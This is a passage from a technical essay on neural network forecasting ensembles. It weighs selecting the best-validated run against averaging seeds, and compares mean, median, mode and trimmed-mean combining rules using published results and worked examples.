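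Within each search, they compared the top-ranked network with a plain average of the top ten. By their significance tests, the average was better on 3 series and worse on 9. For five series, those tests don't match the paper's reported means and standard deviations, and recalculating them gives 4 better and 10 worse. The ten networks' differences in quality favoured selection, as did the many errors they probably shared because they came from one population.

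A weighted average did better. It gave the network ranked $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta i}$, with $\beta = 0.75$ for most series. With ten networks, the first gets 53 per cent of the weight and the second 25 per cent. If the networks' individual errors were independent, this weighting would reduce them about as much as an equal average of three networks. The weighted average was significantly better than the top-ranked network on 10 series and worse on one. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where averaging the best three runs did well when validation data were informative.

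They also averaged the winners of the 30 searches. These winners had different random starts and had evolved different architectures, but each had passed the same kind of selection. Their plain average had a lower error than the average winner on all 21 series. On 7 of those series, it also beat the best of the 30 winners, chosen on the test data.

The median reduction in root mean squared error, relative to the average winner, was 26 per cent, but the gain varied widely. It was 75 per cent on one quasi-periodic series, 4 per cent on both IBM's share price and the S&P 500, and 2 per cent on the Dow Jones index. This pattern is expected, because share prices, like Zhang and Berardi's exchange rate, are mostly unpredictable noise, while a quasi-periodic series has little noise.

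This last comparison does not include the network a forecaster would pick by ranking all 30 winners on validation data. Its test performance would presumably fall between that of the average winner and that of the best one.

### Reservoir networks, where selection won

The strongest recent result in favour of selection comes from *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026), which forecasts quarterly growth in US gross domestic product one quarter ahead from 33 monthly and daily indicators. It uses echo state networks, which are recurrent networks whose inner part, the reservoir, keeps its random starting weights. Training fits only the output layer, by linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

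For each of four designs, they drew 1,000 networks with new random weights. Networks of the same design otherwise differed only in the size of the penalty, which they chose separately for each network by cross-validation on the training data. They combined the forecasts by mean and by median, and also tried follow the leader, a rule that in each quarter uses the network with the lowest total squared error over the previous test quarters. The table gives the mean squared error over 48 quarters, divided by that of always forecasting the average growth in the training data. The first column of results is for a single draw of each design, taken from an earlier study.

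| Design | One earlier draw | Median of 1,000 | Mean of 1,000 | Follow the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reservoir, A | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.664 |
| One reservoir, B | 0.826 | 0.885 | 0.877 | 0.619 |
| Two reservoirs, A | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.660 |
| Two reservoirs, B | 0.682 | 0.737 | 0.730 | 0.587 |

Following the leader gave an error 20 to 29 per cent lower than the mean's. For both B designs, the mean also had a higher error than the single earlier draw.

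With 1,000 networks, the mean forecast is practically the centre of the distribution of forecasts, so a network could beat it by this much only by correcting the centre's errors. Those errors were large enough that a simple autoregression, which predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth, scored 0.758, better than the mean in three of the four designs.

Several features of this experiment help selection. Training can adjust all the weights in an ordinary network, but it cannot fix a poor reservoir. Having more candidates also helps, since under the approximate condition selection requires $rs$ to exceed about $0.58V$ with ten runs, but only $0.31V$ with 1,000. The experiment also repeated the selection every quarter, using recent data that no network had trained on. Picking a run once, on the data already used for early stopping, relies on much weaker evidence.

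Even so, the size of the advantage is surprising. The leader rule's error was in or below the extreme lower tail of the 1,000 individual errors, so it did about as well as the best networks chosen in hindsight. Ballarin and colleagues also prove limits on how far the rule can fall behind the best network, but these don't explain the result. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and independent over time, their simplest limit on the total shortfall for 1,000 networks is

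$$2 + \frac{2\ln 1000 + 4}{\Delta^2} \approx 2 + \frac{17.8}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in expected loss between the best network and the runner-up. The shortfall over 48 quarters can't exceed 48 anyway, so this limit is informative only if $\Delta$ is above 0.62. Among 1,000 random draws of the same design, the gap is surely far smaller.

The advantage persisted when Ballarin and colleagues capped the largest losses, redrew the ensembles and used fewer indicators. But 48 quarters from one country is a small sample, and a few unusual quarters can dominate squared error. I would want to see the same result in other countries before expecting gains this large elsewhere.

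Following the leader did worse than the plain mean for two of the four designs when the 1,000 networks had preset penalties of very different sizes (0.896 against 0.826, and 0.907 against 0.741). AdaHedge instead gives every network a weight that falls exponentially with its accumulated loss, and adjusts how steeply the weights fall as results come in. It beat the plain mean in all 16 combinations of design and type of ensemble. Weighting each network by the inverse of its recent squared error gave almost the same result as the plain mean when the networks differed only in their random draws (0.915 against 0.918 for the first design).

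On other series, accuracy may vary less between random draws, which would leave less to gain from selecting the best one. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests networks of the same general type on many monthly and quarterly series. Overall accuracy was reasonably stable across draws, but an occasional bad draw produced large errors on a particular series. The paper suggests averaging several draws to address this.

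### Five seeds for drought forecasts

In *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026) provide unusually detailed results for ordinary networks, in which training adjusts every layer. They forecast SPEI, a drought index, for the eight divisions of Bangladesh. The index compares rainfall minus potential evaporation over the latest 3, 6 or 12 months with what is normal for the time of year. The networks were convolutional, recurrent or a mixture of the two, and each had five runs that differed only in seed. The test data covered 2019 to 2024, with 576 monthly values across the divisions.

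Ahnaf and Sarkar measured skill as one minus the ratio of the network's MSE to that of persistence, a forecast that repeats the latest value. They tested the five-run mean forecast only against persistence, but they also published the average difference between its squared error and that of persistence, along with the skill of every run, so the mean can be compared with each run. The table makes this comparison for the network they carried forward at each timescale. The mean forecast's skill is calculated from rounded figures, so its last digit is approximate.

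| Index and lead | Range over five runs | Average of the five skills | Skill of the mean forecast | Runs that beat the mean forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-month, 1 month ahead | 0.390 to 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 2 |
| 3-month, 2 months ahead | 0.385 to 0.411 | 0.394 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 3-month, 3 months ahead | 0.349 to 0.360 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 0 |
| 6-month, 1 month ahead | 0.298 to 0.413 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 2 |
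| 6-month, 2 months ahead | 0.318 to 0.484 | 0.367 | 0.397 | 1 |
| 6-month, 3 months ahead | 0.324 to 0.420 | 0.367 | 0.394 | 1 |
| 12-month, 1 month ahead | 0.085 to 0.190 | 0.148 | 0.224 | 0 |
| 12-month, 2 months ahead | −0.483 to 0.140 | −0.025 | 0.129 | 2 |
| 12-month, 3 months ahead | −0.702 to 0.170 | −0.129 | 0.057 | 1 |

Across all 18 cases, including those from the other networks, the mean forecast beat 73 of the 90 individual runs. It beat all five runs in six cases, and at most two runs beat it in any case. Its MSE was between 1 and 16 per cent lower than the average run's, with a median reduction of 5 per cent.

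The largest reduction was for the 12-month index three months ahead, where one run performed very badly. The average run was worse than persistence, while the mean forecast was slightly but not significantly better than persistence. The same happened two months ahead. In both cases, some good runs beat the mean forecast because it included the bad run.

These figures can also be used to estimate how closely validation error would have to track test error for selection to win. For five runs, $e_K$ is 1.16, and the published scores give estimates of the gain from averaging and the spread $s$. Under the approximate condition, the correlation $r$ between validation and test error that selection needs to match the mean was at least 0.34 in all 18 cases, with a median of about 0.7. In five cases it was above 1, so even a perfect ranking would not have been enough. Estimates from five runs are rough,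 and all 18 cases share the same test years, but a correlation of 0.7 across runs that differ only in seed would be remarkably high.

Validation loss can fail to reveal a poor seed, as in one rainfall study. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) used one seed for forecasts up to 66 hours ahead. At 72 hours, the network with that seed did unusually poorly on the test data and was the weakest of five, although its training and validation losses looked just like those of the other seeds. The Brier skill score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts relative to a reference forecast, differed by about 0.02 between the weakest and strongest seeds, roughly the width of one confidence interval.

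For 72 hours, the final results use one of the strongest seeds instead. According to the paper, this makes the results somewhat optimistic, because test performance influenced the choice. Averaging all five existing networks would have been safer.

### When the "single" model is already an ensemble

In forecasting papers, an ensemble's "individual model" sometimes combines several runs. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022), Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues trained four neural designs on series from the M3 forecasting competition, running each design 50 times from different random starting weights. They treated the median forecast of each design's 50 runs as an individual model. A larger ensemble took the median of all 200 runs.

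| Forecast | sMAPE, 1,045 monthly series | MASE, same series | sMAPE, all 3,003 series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepAR, 50 runs | 11.25 | 0.93 | 12.71 |
| Feed-forward network, 50 runs | 11.51 | 0.91 | 13.37 |
| Transformer, 50 runs | 11.36 | 0.96 | 13.42 |
| WaveNet, 50 runs | 11.51 | 0.97 | 13.96 |
| All four, 200 runs | 10.41 | 0.86 | 12.27 |

The 200-run ensemble had an sMAPE 7 per cent lower than that of the best single design on the monthly series, and 3 per cent lower across all the series. But on the 174 series that fit none of the usual yearly, quarterly or monthly categories, DeepAR alone did better, scoring 4.13 to the ensemble's 4.32.

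Almost all of this further improvement must come from combining designs whose runs centre on different forecasts, not from averaging over seeds, because each design's forecast was already the median of 50 runs and little seed variance remained. This agrees with Zhang and Berardi, who found that varying the architecture helped when varying only the starting weights did not. It also suggests that someone who has averaged plenty of seeds should try a second design before training more runs of the first.

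*Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside forecasting. It describes a winning entry in a contest to predict quantities on an aircraft's surface. A single network did well on validation data but worse on the hidden test. Averaging seven networks that differed only in seed raised the hidden-test score from 8.58 to 8.65. The paper attributes the small size of the gain to the networks' shared training data, which gave them similar weaknesses, and then describes training networks on different splits of the data.

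### River flow: two practices, no direct comparison

Hydrologists use both selection and averaging. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) trained a benchmark LSTM to predict daily river flow. For each catchment, it used ten seeds at each of four input lengths and kept the run with the best validation performance. The validation data covered about seven years, much more than most forecasters have, and the different input lengths may have created some real differences between the 40 runs.

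In 2021, Kratzert and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten LSTMs with different seeds, weighting each equally. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) calls their result the best reported on a widely used set of American catchments. The measure was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the observed flow. Its median over 531 catchments was 0.821 for the ensemble and 0.705 for a conventional hydrological model.

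We can't tell from that comparison how much the averaging contributed, because a single LSTM might also have beaten the conventional model. But when an LSTM is the benchmark for a new method, using a selected run makes the new method look better than it should if the mean of the runs would have been more accurate.

### The missing rival

There is strong evidence that averaging forecasts across seeds beats the average run. For squared error this follows mathematically, and the drought results suggest a typical gain of a few per cent, with much larger gains when a run fails. There is far less direct evidence that averaging beats the run with the best validation score. Zhang and Berardi found no improvement over keeping the best network, and in the reservoir study selection did clearly better. Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria's results depend on how they built the ensemble, and their networks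 also differed in architecture. Heskes found that averaging beat keeping the apparent best network, but those networks were trained on different samples.

Many other papers, including those by Kourentzes and colleagues and by Makridakis and colleagues, do not compare the ensemble with a selected run. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which predicts insurance claims, reports the score of the averaged predictions from five seeds beside the mean score of the single seeds. This isolates the effect of averaging but does not show whether averaging beats selection.

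This omission matters little if $r$ is near zero, but if $r$ is moderate, comparing the mean with the average run overstates the advantage of averaging. In a typical drought case, selection would need a correlation of about 0.7 to match the mean. A correlation of 0.35 would recover half of the gain from averaging, so the mean would still be more accurate, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

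Researchers who train a seed ensemble with early stopping already have a validation error for every run, so they could fill this gap without further training by adding the best validation run to their results table.

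## Should the runs be combined by mean, median or mode?

The theory so far mostly concerns the mean, but forecasters often use the median instead, as Makridakis and colleagues did for each design's 50 runs. Jiang and colleagues call these the two most common fixed rules, and say that large-scale applications often favour the median because extreme forecasts affect it less and it needs little tuning. The mode is used much less often. The choice can matter a lot when a few forecasts lie far from the rest, though it makes little difference if the runs agree closely.

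### Three definitions and two examples

The mean is the sum of the $K$ forecasts for a target, divided by $K$. The median is the middle forecast after sorting, or the average of the two middle ones if $K$ is even. The mode is the value around which the forecasts are most densely packed. Two runs almost never give exactly the same number, so an analyst has to estimate that density. Kourentzes and colleagues, who proposed the mode as a rule for neural forecasters, use a kernel density estimate. It places a small bell curve on each forecast $f_m$ and adds up the curves:

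$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{Kh}\sum_{m=1}^{K} \phi\left(\frac{x - f_m}{h}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of each curve. The mode is the $x$ at which $\hat p(x)$ is highest.

With a very small bandwidth, every forecast gets its own equally high peak, so the mode is arbitrary. With a very large one, the curves merge into a single hump that peaks at the mean. A common compromise is $h = (4/3K)^{1/5}\,\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. This suits roughly normal forecasts, but Kourentzes and colleagues preferred an automatic method that doesn't assume normality. If the curve has several peaks, they take the one closest to the previous value of the series or the forecast path.

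The table applies the three rules to two sets of five runs, with the common bandwidth rule for the mode.

| Rule | Runs 98, 100, 101, 103, 158; outcome 102 | Error | Runs 90, 91, 92, 110, 117; outcome 100 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 112 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Median | 101 | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Mode | 100.7 | 1.3 | 92.5 | 7.5 |

The run that forecast 158 has failed, and it pulls the mean up by more than 11. The median would be 101 whether that run forecast 158 or 1,580. The mode is almost as robust, but the failed run still affects it by inflating $\hat\sigma$, which raises the bandwidth to 19.8. With a bandwidth of 1 the mode would be 100.5, and with 100 it would be about 111, close to the mean.

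In the other set, no run has failed. Three runs are too low by 8 to 10, two are too high by 10 and 17, and the errors cancel exactly in the mean. The median is too low by 8 because it does not depend on how far the two high forecasts lie above it.

The forecasts alone don't show which situation applies. If the outcome in the first set had been 150, only the run at 158 would have forecast a jump. The median would have missed by 49 and the mean by 38.

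### What the mean and the median guarantee

The mean forecast's absolute or squared error is never larger than the average error of the individual runs, because both measures are convex. But one terrible run can greatly raise that average. In the set with the failed run, the absolute errors are 4, 2, 1, 1 and 56, which average 12.8. The mean forecast's error of 10 is below that average, but four of the five runs were closer to the outcome.

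The median has a different guarantee. For every target, at least half the runs are no closer to the outcome than the median is. Suppose $K$ is odd and the outcome is at or above the median. Then $(K+1)/2$ of the runs forecast the median or something lower, so none of them is closer. If the outcome is below the median, the same argument applies to the runs at or above the median. In both cases, these runs are on the same side of the outcome as the median and at least as far from it, so the guarantee holds for any error measure that grows as a forecast moves away from the outcome in either direction. That includes sMAPE, for which the mean has no guarantee.

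In *Interpreting Point Predictions*, Manski explains algebraically why the mean or median of a group's predictions is commonly found to be more accurate than the individual predictions. For the median, however, the algebra shows only that it is at least as accurate as half the runs on each target. That half can differ between targets, so one run can still beat the median over a whole test set.

The median can also be worse than the average run. If its absolute error is $e$, at least $(K+1)/2$ runs have an error of $e$ or more, and the rest could be exactly right. So

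$$e \le \frac{2K}{K+1} \times \text{average absolute error of the runs}$$

The median's error can be at most 1.67 times the runs' average error with five runs, and 1.98 times with 99. Five runs reach the limit when three forecast 90, two forecast 100 and the outcome is 100. The median then misses by 10, while the mean misses by 6, which is also the runs' average error. The median does this badly only when a narrow majority of runs make the same error and the rest are exactly right.

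### The price of robustness when no run fails

If the forecasts are normally distributed across seeds, the mean, median and mode all converge to the same value as runs are added, but the mean converges fastest. With $K$ runs, the variance of the mean is $V/K$, where $V$ is the variance across seeds. In large ensembles, the variance of the median is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as large.

The mode is noisier still. The density curve is nearly flat around its peak, so small changes in where the nearby forecasts fall can move the peak a long way. For normal forecasts and a bandwidth of $g$ standard deviations, a large-sample calculation gives

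$$\text{Var(mode)} \approx \frac{V}{K}\cdot\frac{(1+g^2)^3}{2\sqrt2\; g^3\,(1+g^2/2)^{3/2}}$$

As $g$ grows, this approaches $V/K$, because the mode converges to the mean. The table gives the variance of each combining rule as a multiple of $V$, again using the common bandwidth rule. The figures for the mode are approximate, especially with ten runs.

| Runs | Mean | Median | Mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
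| 10 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

In the earlier example with $A = 0.34$ and $V = 0.06$, combining ten runs gives an expected MSE of 0.346 with the mean, 0.348 with the median and about 0.356 with the mode. The median's error is less than 1 per cent higher than the mean's, and the gap shrinks towards zero as runs are added.

A single failed run increases the error of the mean by far more than that. In the earlier example of nine healthy runs and one that was always 3 units too high, the mean of all ten had an expected MSE of 0.43, compared with 0.343 without the failed run. The median of all ten has about 0.345, so it avoids almost all of the increase without anyone having to identify the failed run.

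With many runs, variance becomes negligible and the rules differ only in the value each approaches. If the distribution of forecasts across seeds is skewed, its mean, median and peak differ, and any of the three could be closest to the best possible forecast. Theory doesn't determine which one is. But as Kourentzes and colleagues note, the mean and median of a distribution can't be more than one standard deviation apart, so these two combinations differ only slightly when the runs do.

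### The median of the runs is not the median of the outcome

Judging forecasts by MASE, which uses absolute error, does not by itself justify taking the median of the runs. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) explains that the mean of the outcome's distribution is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, and the median of that distribution has the lowest expected absolute error. This result concerns the distribution of the outcome, which is not the same as the distribution of the runs.

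But the spread of the runs comes from their seeds, not from the uncertainty of the outcome. Suppose a product sells nothing on a random 60 per cent of days and 50 units on the other 40 per cent. The mean of daily sales is 20 and the median is 0. Networks trained on squared error will forecast about 20 every day, and three runs might give 18, 20 and 23. The median of these runs, 20, has an expected absolute error of 24, while a forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 20.

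To forecast the outcome's median, the analyst has to train each run on absolute error. All the runs will then forecast something near 0, and the analyst can combine them by either mean or median. A mismatch between the training and evaluation measures can also affect published comparisons. In an infectious disease example from *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, a naive method beat a statistical model's one-step forecasts in absolute error, but those forecasts were designed to be optimal only for squared error. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), squared error is the most popular measure in academic work, followed by absolute error and absolute percentage error, so a forecaster will often see results based on a different measure from the one used in training.

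### The test on 3,443 monthly series

The strongest evidence against the mean comes from Kourentzes and colleagues, who used 3,000 monthly series from a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis database and 443 monthly retail series from the UK Office for National Statistics. Every series had at least nine years of data. They used the last 18 months for testing and the 18 months before that for validation.

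For each series, they chose the lags by stepwise regression and the number of hidden nodes, up to 60, by validation error. They then trained up to 100 perceptrons with different random starting weights, using early stopping. They forecast the next 12 months from each of seven origins in the test period and measured the MASE, with last month's value as the naive forecast. They also tried bagging, training each network on a resampled series.

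The table shows results for networks that differed only in their starting weights. The first number in each cell is the mean MASE across all series, and the number in brackets is the median.

| Data | Runs | Mean | Median | Mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | 10 | 1.05 (0.64) | 0.95 (0.62) | 1.17 (0.70) |
| Economic | 30 | 1.01 (0.64) | 0.91 (0.62) | 0.90 (0.62) |
| Economic | 100 | 1.01 (0.64) | 0.91 (0.62) | 0.88 (0.61) |
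| Retail | 10 | 1.34 (0.97) | 1.14 (0.91) | 1.27 (0.97) |
| Retail | 30 | 1.31 (0.96) | 1.13 (0.89) | 1.11 (0.90) |
| Retail | 100 | 1.28 (0.96) | 1.13 (0.89) | 1.12 (0.90) |

With 100 runs, using the median instead of the mean lowered the average MASE by 10 per cent on the economic series and 12 per cent on the retail series. Over both datasets, the mode was significantly better than the median, which was significantly better than the mean. Bagging left this ordering almost unchanged.

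On the economic series, most of the gain must come from a small number of series, because the average MASE fell by 0.10 but the MASE of the middle series fell by only 0.02. If the median's gain were 0.02 on 99 per cent of the series, it would have to average about 8 on the remaining 30 to give an overall gain of 0.10. A few series affect the average even more for exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that gives recent values more weight. It matched the median combination on the middle series, at 0.62, but its average MASE was 3.43. On the retail data, the middle series improved by 0.07, so the benefit was probably spread more widely.

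The design of the experiment makes outlying runs likely. The shortest economic series had 111 values, with 75 left for training after the validation and test data were set aside. A network with three lags and 60 hidden nodes has 301 weights, so it can fit 75 values in many ways, some of which give wild forecasts for inputs slightly outside the training range. Kourentzes and colleagues also removed trends by forecasting month-to-month changes, and errors in these add up over a 12-month forecast.

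On the economic series, the gap between the mean and the median was 0.10 with both 30 and 100 runs. If the wild forecasts had been equally likely to be too high or too low, and not too extreme, the mean of 100 runs should have come close to the median. Either the forecasts were skewed on the difficult series, or some were so extreme that averaging 100 runs was not enough to dilute them.

The mode needed at least 30 runs. With ten, its average MASE on the economic series was 1.17, worse than the mean's 1.05 and the naive forecast's 1.11. Ten forecasts are too few to show the shape of their distribution, so the highest peak may only mark a place where three or four of them happened to fall close together. Beyond 30 runs, the mode beat the median by 0.01 to 0.03 in average MASE, though on the retail data the median did slightly better on the middle series. That seems a small gain for the extra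 work of choosing a bandwidth and handling multiple peaks.

Kourentzes and colleagues also report, without giving scores, that their ensembles beat the best single network.

### Where the mean does as well or better

Research on combining forecasts in general doesn't show the same clear advantage for the median. Wang and colleagues found little consensus. They report that McNees (1992) found no significant difference between the mean and the median, Stock and Watson (2004) favoured the mean, and Agnew (1985) favoured the median. Francis Galton also favoured the median in 1907, after finding that the median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was within nine pounds of the truth.

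These studies mostly combined different methods or different people's judgements. Established statistical methods and professional economists rarely make errors as extreme as a badly trained network can. The median's resistance to outliers is therefore less useful, and the size of an unusual forecast is more likely to contain information.

Results from recent neural network experiments also vary. In Ballarin and colleagues' experiments with reservoir networks, the mean of 1,000 networks that differed mainly in their random weights had a squared error 0.9 to 2.2 per cent lower than the median's across all four designs. With this many networks, the median's extra variance is too small to explain the difference, so the underlying mean of the forecasts must have been slightly more accurate than the underlying median. Perhaps a minority of networks correctly predicted large movements in growth,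 which would shift the mean but barely change the median.

The mean beat the median by more when the networks' settings varied as well. It was better in all 16 combinations of design and type of ensemble, and in one of them its score was 0.832, compared with 0.967 for the median. About a fifth of the networks in that ensemble had such a heavy penalty on large weights that their forecasts were close to zero. The median forecast was probably often small too, while the mean still reflected the networks that forecast larger changes. Outlying forecasts may be less harmful in reservoir networks because penalised linear regression has a single solution and limits extreme weights.

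Random reservoirs can still produce bad outliers. Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing*, trained 157,500 networks with the same settings on the same data from the Hénon map, a chaotic system. Their errors had a long tail, with a few networks doing extremely badly. In a set of 100 networks, the errors differed by a factor of almost 100. The plain mean was nearly as accurate as the best networks in the set, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether the set included one of the very bad networks.

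They reduced this dependence by weighting each network by the inverse square root of its error in earlier tests. The weighted mean was more accurate and varied less between ensembles. They didn't test the median, but it should help with long tails. Weighting seeds usually doesn't work, but it can here because a hundredfold difference in error is not just luck on a short validation window.

The choice hardly matters when there are no outlying runs. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) reports results for ten-seed ensembles that forecast the S&P 500. The root mean squared errors of ten recurrent networks ranged from 53.24 to 54.41, and the error of their mean forecast was 0.26 lower than the networks' average error. This reduction implies a variance across seeds of about 31, by the ambiguity identity. Using the median instead would have raised the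 error by about 0.01 if the forecasts were normally distributed.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found a similar near-tie with a system based on language models, which forecast each question ten times. The combined forecasts had an error score of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. Each forecast was a probability, so even a failed attempt had to lie between 0 and 1.

### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the highest and lowest forecasts for each target and averages the rest, as in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2015). A winsorised mean replaces each extreme forecast with the nearest remaining one instead of dropping it. For the two sets of five runs above, dropping one forecast from each end gives trimmed means of 101.3 and 97.7, with errors of 0.7 and 2.3. Both are much smaller than the mean's error of 10 in one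 set and the median's error of 8 in the other.

Some papers use the term "trimmed average" differently. *Combining Multiple Time Series Models Through A Robust Weighted Mechanism* (2013) uses it for an average that leaves out the models with the worst past performance. That is a form of selection and depends on validation data, whereas trimming the extreme forecasts requires no outcomes.

With normally distributed forecasts and a large ensemble, trimming 10 per cent of the forecasts from each end before averaging gives about 6 per cent more seed variance than the plain mean, while the median gives 57 per cent more. The trimmed mean protects less against failed runs, however. With ten runs, it drops only the highest and lowest forecasts, so if two runs fail on the same side, one stays in the average. The median of ten runs can withstand four failures.

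Wang and colleagues report that Jose and Winkler found trimmed and winsorised means most appealing when the individual forecasts varied a lot. In *AIA Forecaster*, where extreme forecasts were limited, trimming made no useful difference (0.1142, against 0.1140 for the plain mean). *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) proposes a more elaborate method that chooses a subset of forecasts based on robustness, accuracy and diversity together, but argues that diversity doesn't always need attention. Runs that differ only in seed have little systematic difference in accuracy or diversity to exploit, so simple trimming should be enough.

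The right rule also depends on the number of runs. *N-BEATS* (2019) takes the median of 180 networks, which span three training losses, six input lengths and different random starts. A later variant, described in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021), takes the mean of four. The median of four forecasts is a trimmed mean, because it averages the middle two. These papers' choices don't show which rule would have scored better, but the median's extra variance matters less with 180 networks than with four.

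The median and trimmed mean can reduce the effect of failures that validation misses. Dropping the runs with the worst validation errors removes those that fail everywhere, but not a run that forecasts well for most inputs and wildly for a few unusual ones absent from the validation data. The median and trimmed mean combine the forecasts for each target separately, so they keep that run's good forecasts and limit the influence of its wild ones.

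An analyst can check for this problem before the outcome is known by comparing the mean and median of the current forecasts. For ten normally distributed runs, the gap between the two has a standard deviation about a fifth as large as that of the runs themselves. If the runs have a standard deviation of 5 units, a gap of 1 unit is unremarkable, but a gap of 4 suggests an outlying run or a skewed distribution. Plotting the runs will usually show which. I would use the mean for small ensembles with no such gap, and the median for larger ones trained on short, erratic series.

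### Combining whole paths

A forecast often covers a path of several steps, and forecasters normally combine the runs separately at each step. The total of the mean path equals the mean of the runs' totals, but the total of the median path may not equal the median of those totals.

Suppose three runs all forecast one month of high sales in the next quarter, but disagree about which month it will be.

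| Forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 180 |
| Run 2 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 180 |
| Run 3 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Mean at each step | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Median at each step | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

Every run forecasts a total of 180 for the quarter, but the median path adds up to 120, so a shop that ordered stock from it would order a third too little. The mode gives the same path, because in each month two of the three runs forecast 40. The mean path has the right total but spreads the peak over all three months, so neither path resembles any of the runs.

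If the total matters, the forecaster should add up each run's path first and then take the median of the totals. If the shape of the path matters, one option is to use the run whose whole path is closest to the others. This keeps a peak at its full height but loses the reduction in error from averaging.

The mean can also produce impossible combinations of values over long horizons. In the Hénon experiment, Estevez Moya and colleagues found that the networks' forecasts first spread in both directions along a narrow curve through the true state, so their errors largely cancelled. By step 28 the forecasts had spread so far around a bend in the curve that their mean lay off the curve, at a state the system never visits.

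They also tried combining the networks during the forecast instead of at the end. At each step they averaged the one-step forecasts and fed the average back to every network as its next input, which kept the networks' forecasts close together. This extended the forecast's useful range by only one or two steps.

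## How many runs are needed, and how should each be trained?

The mean of $M$ runs has an expected MSE of $A + B/M$, where $B$ is the seed variance and $A$ is the error that more runs can't remove. Averaging can lower the expected MSE by at most $B$, and $M$ runs achieve $1 - 1/M$ of that reduction, which is 50 per cent with two runs, 80 with five, 90 with ten and 95 with 20. Whether the rest is worth the extra runs depends on the size of $B$, which depends partly on how the analyst trains each run. The best way to train a single network is often not the best way to train the members of an ensemble.

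### Sunspots, from one network to infinitely many

Naftaly and colleagues measured how ensemble size affects the error in forecasts of yearly sunspot numbers. Their networks forecast each year's number from those of the previous 12 years. They used 1701 to 1920 for training, holding back 35 randomly chosen years as validation data, and 1921 to 1955 for testing. Their relative error is the MSE divided by the variance of the series, so always forecasting the average would score about 1.

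In one experiment, forecasts were averaged within groups of 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights. The errors of several groups of the same size were then averaged. These average errors lay close to a straight line when plotted against $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of networks in a group. Extending the line to $1/M = 0$ gave an estimate of the error for infinitely many networks, and the average error for groups of 20 was already close to it.

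For ordinary feedforward networks with a learning rate of 0.001, the relative error was 0.0764 for single networks and 0.0713 for groups of 20. These two figures are enough to fit the formula:

$$A + B = 0.0764, \qquad A + \frac{B}{20} = 0.0713 \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \approx 0.0054, \quad A \approx 0.0710$$

| Runs averaged | Relative error from the fit | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
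| 1 | 0.0764 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0737 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.0721 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.0716 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0713 | 95% |
| No limit | 0.0710 | 100% |

The first four extra runs lower the error by 0.0043, and all further runs together could lower it by only another 0.0011.

Naftaly and colleagues trained for a long time and took both measured figures from the lowest points of the test curves, which a forecaster couldn't have located in advance. The ensemble also reaches its minimum later in training than a single network does. At that later point a single network's error is at least 0.0764, so $B$ is at least 0.0054 and $A$ is at most 0.0710. The 80 per cent for five runs is unaffected because it comes from the formula.

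### What could produce an exponent of 0.81?

The second dataset came from a 1993 energy forecasting competition and contained 3,344 hourly daylight readings from sunlight sensors. Naftaly and colleagues trained 60 networks on 1,000 cases and tested them on 500. The networks predicted the reading of a sensor that motors kept pointed at the sun, using the readings of four fixed sensors, the date and the target's last five values. A straight line in $1/M$ fitted poorly, so they fitted $aM^{-k} + b$ instead. The fitted exponent $k$ was 0.81, which they took as a sign of correlation between the networks.

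As explained earlier, a shared training sample adds a constant to the error curve but doesn't change its shape. The fit used the MSE of every run after 20,000 epochs, so the expected error should follow $1/M$ exactly.

Chance in the grouping is a more likely cause. The ensemble sizes were the divisors of 60 (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60), so Naftaly and colleagues probably split the 60 networks into equal, non-overlapping groups. That would give only two groups of 30 and one of 60.

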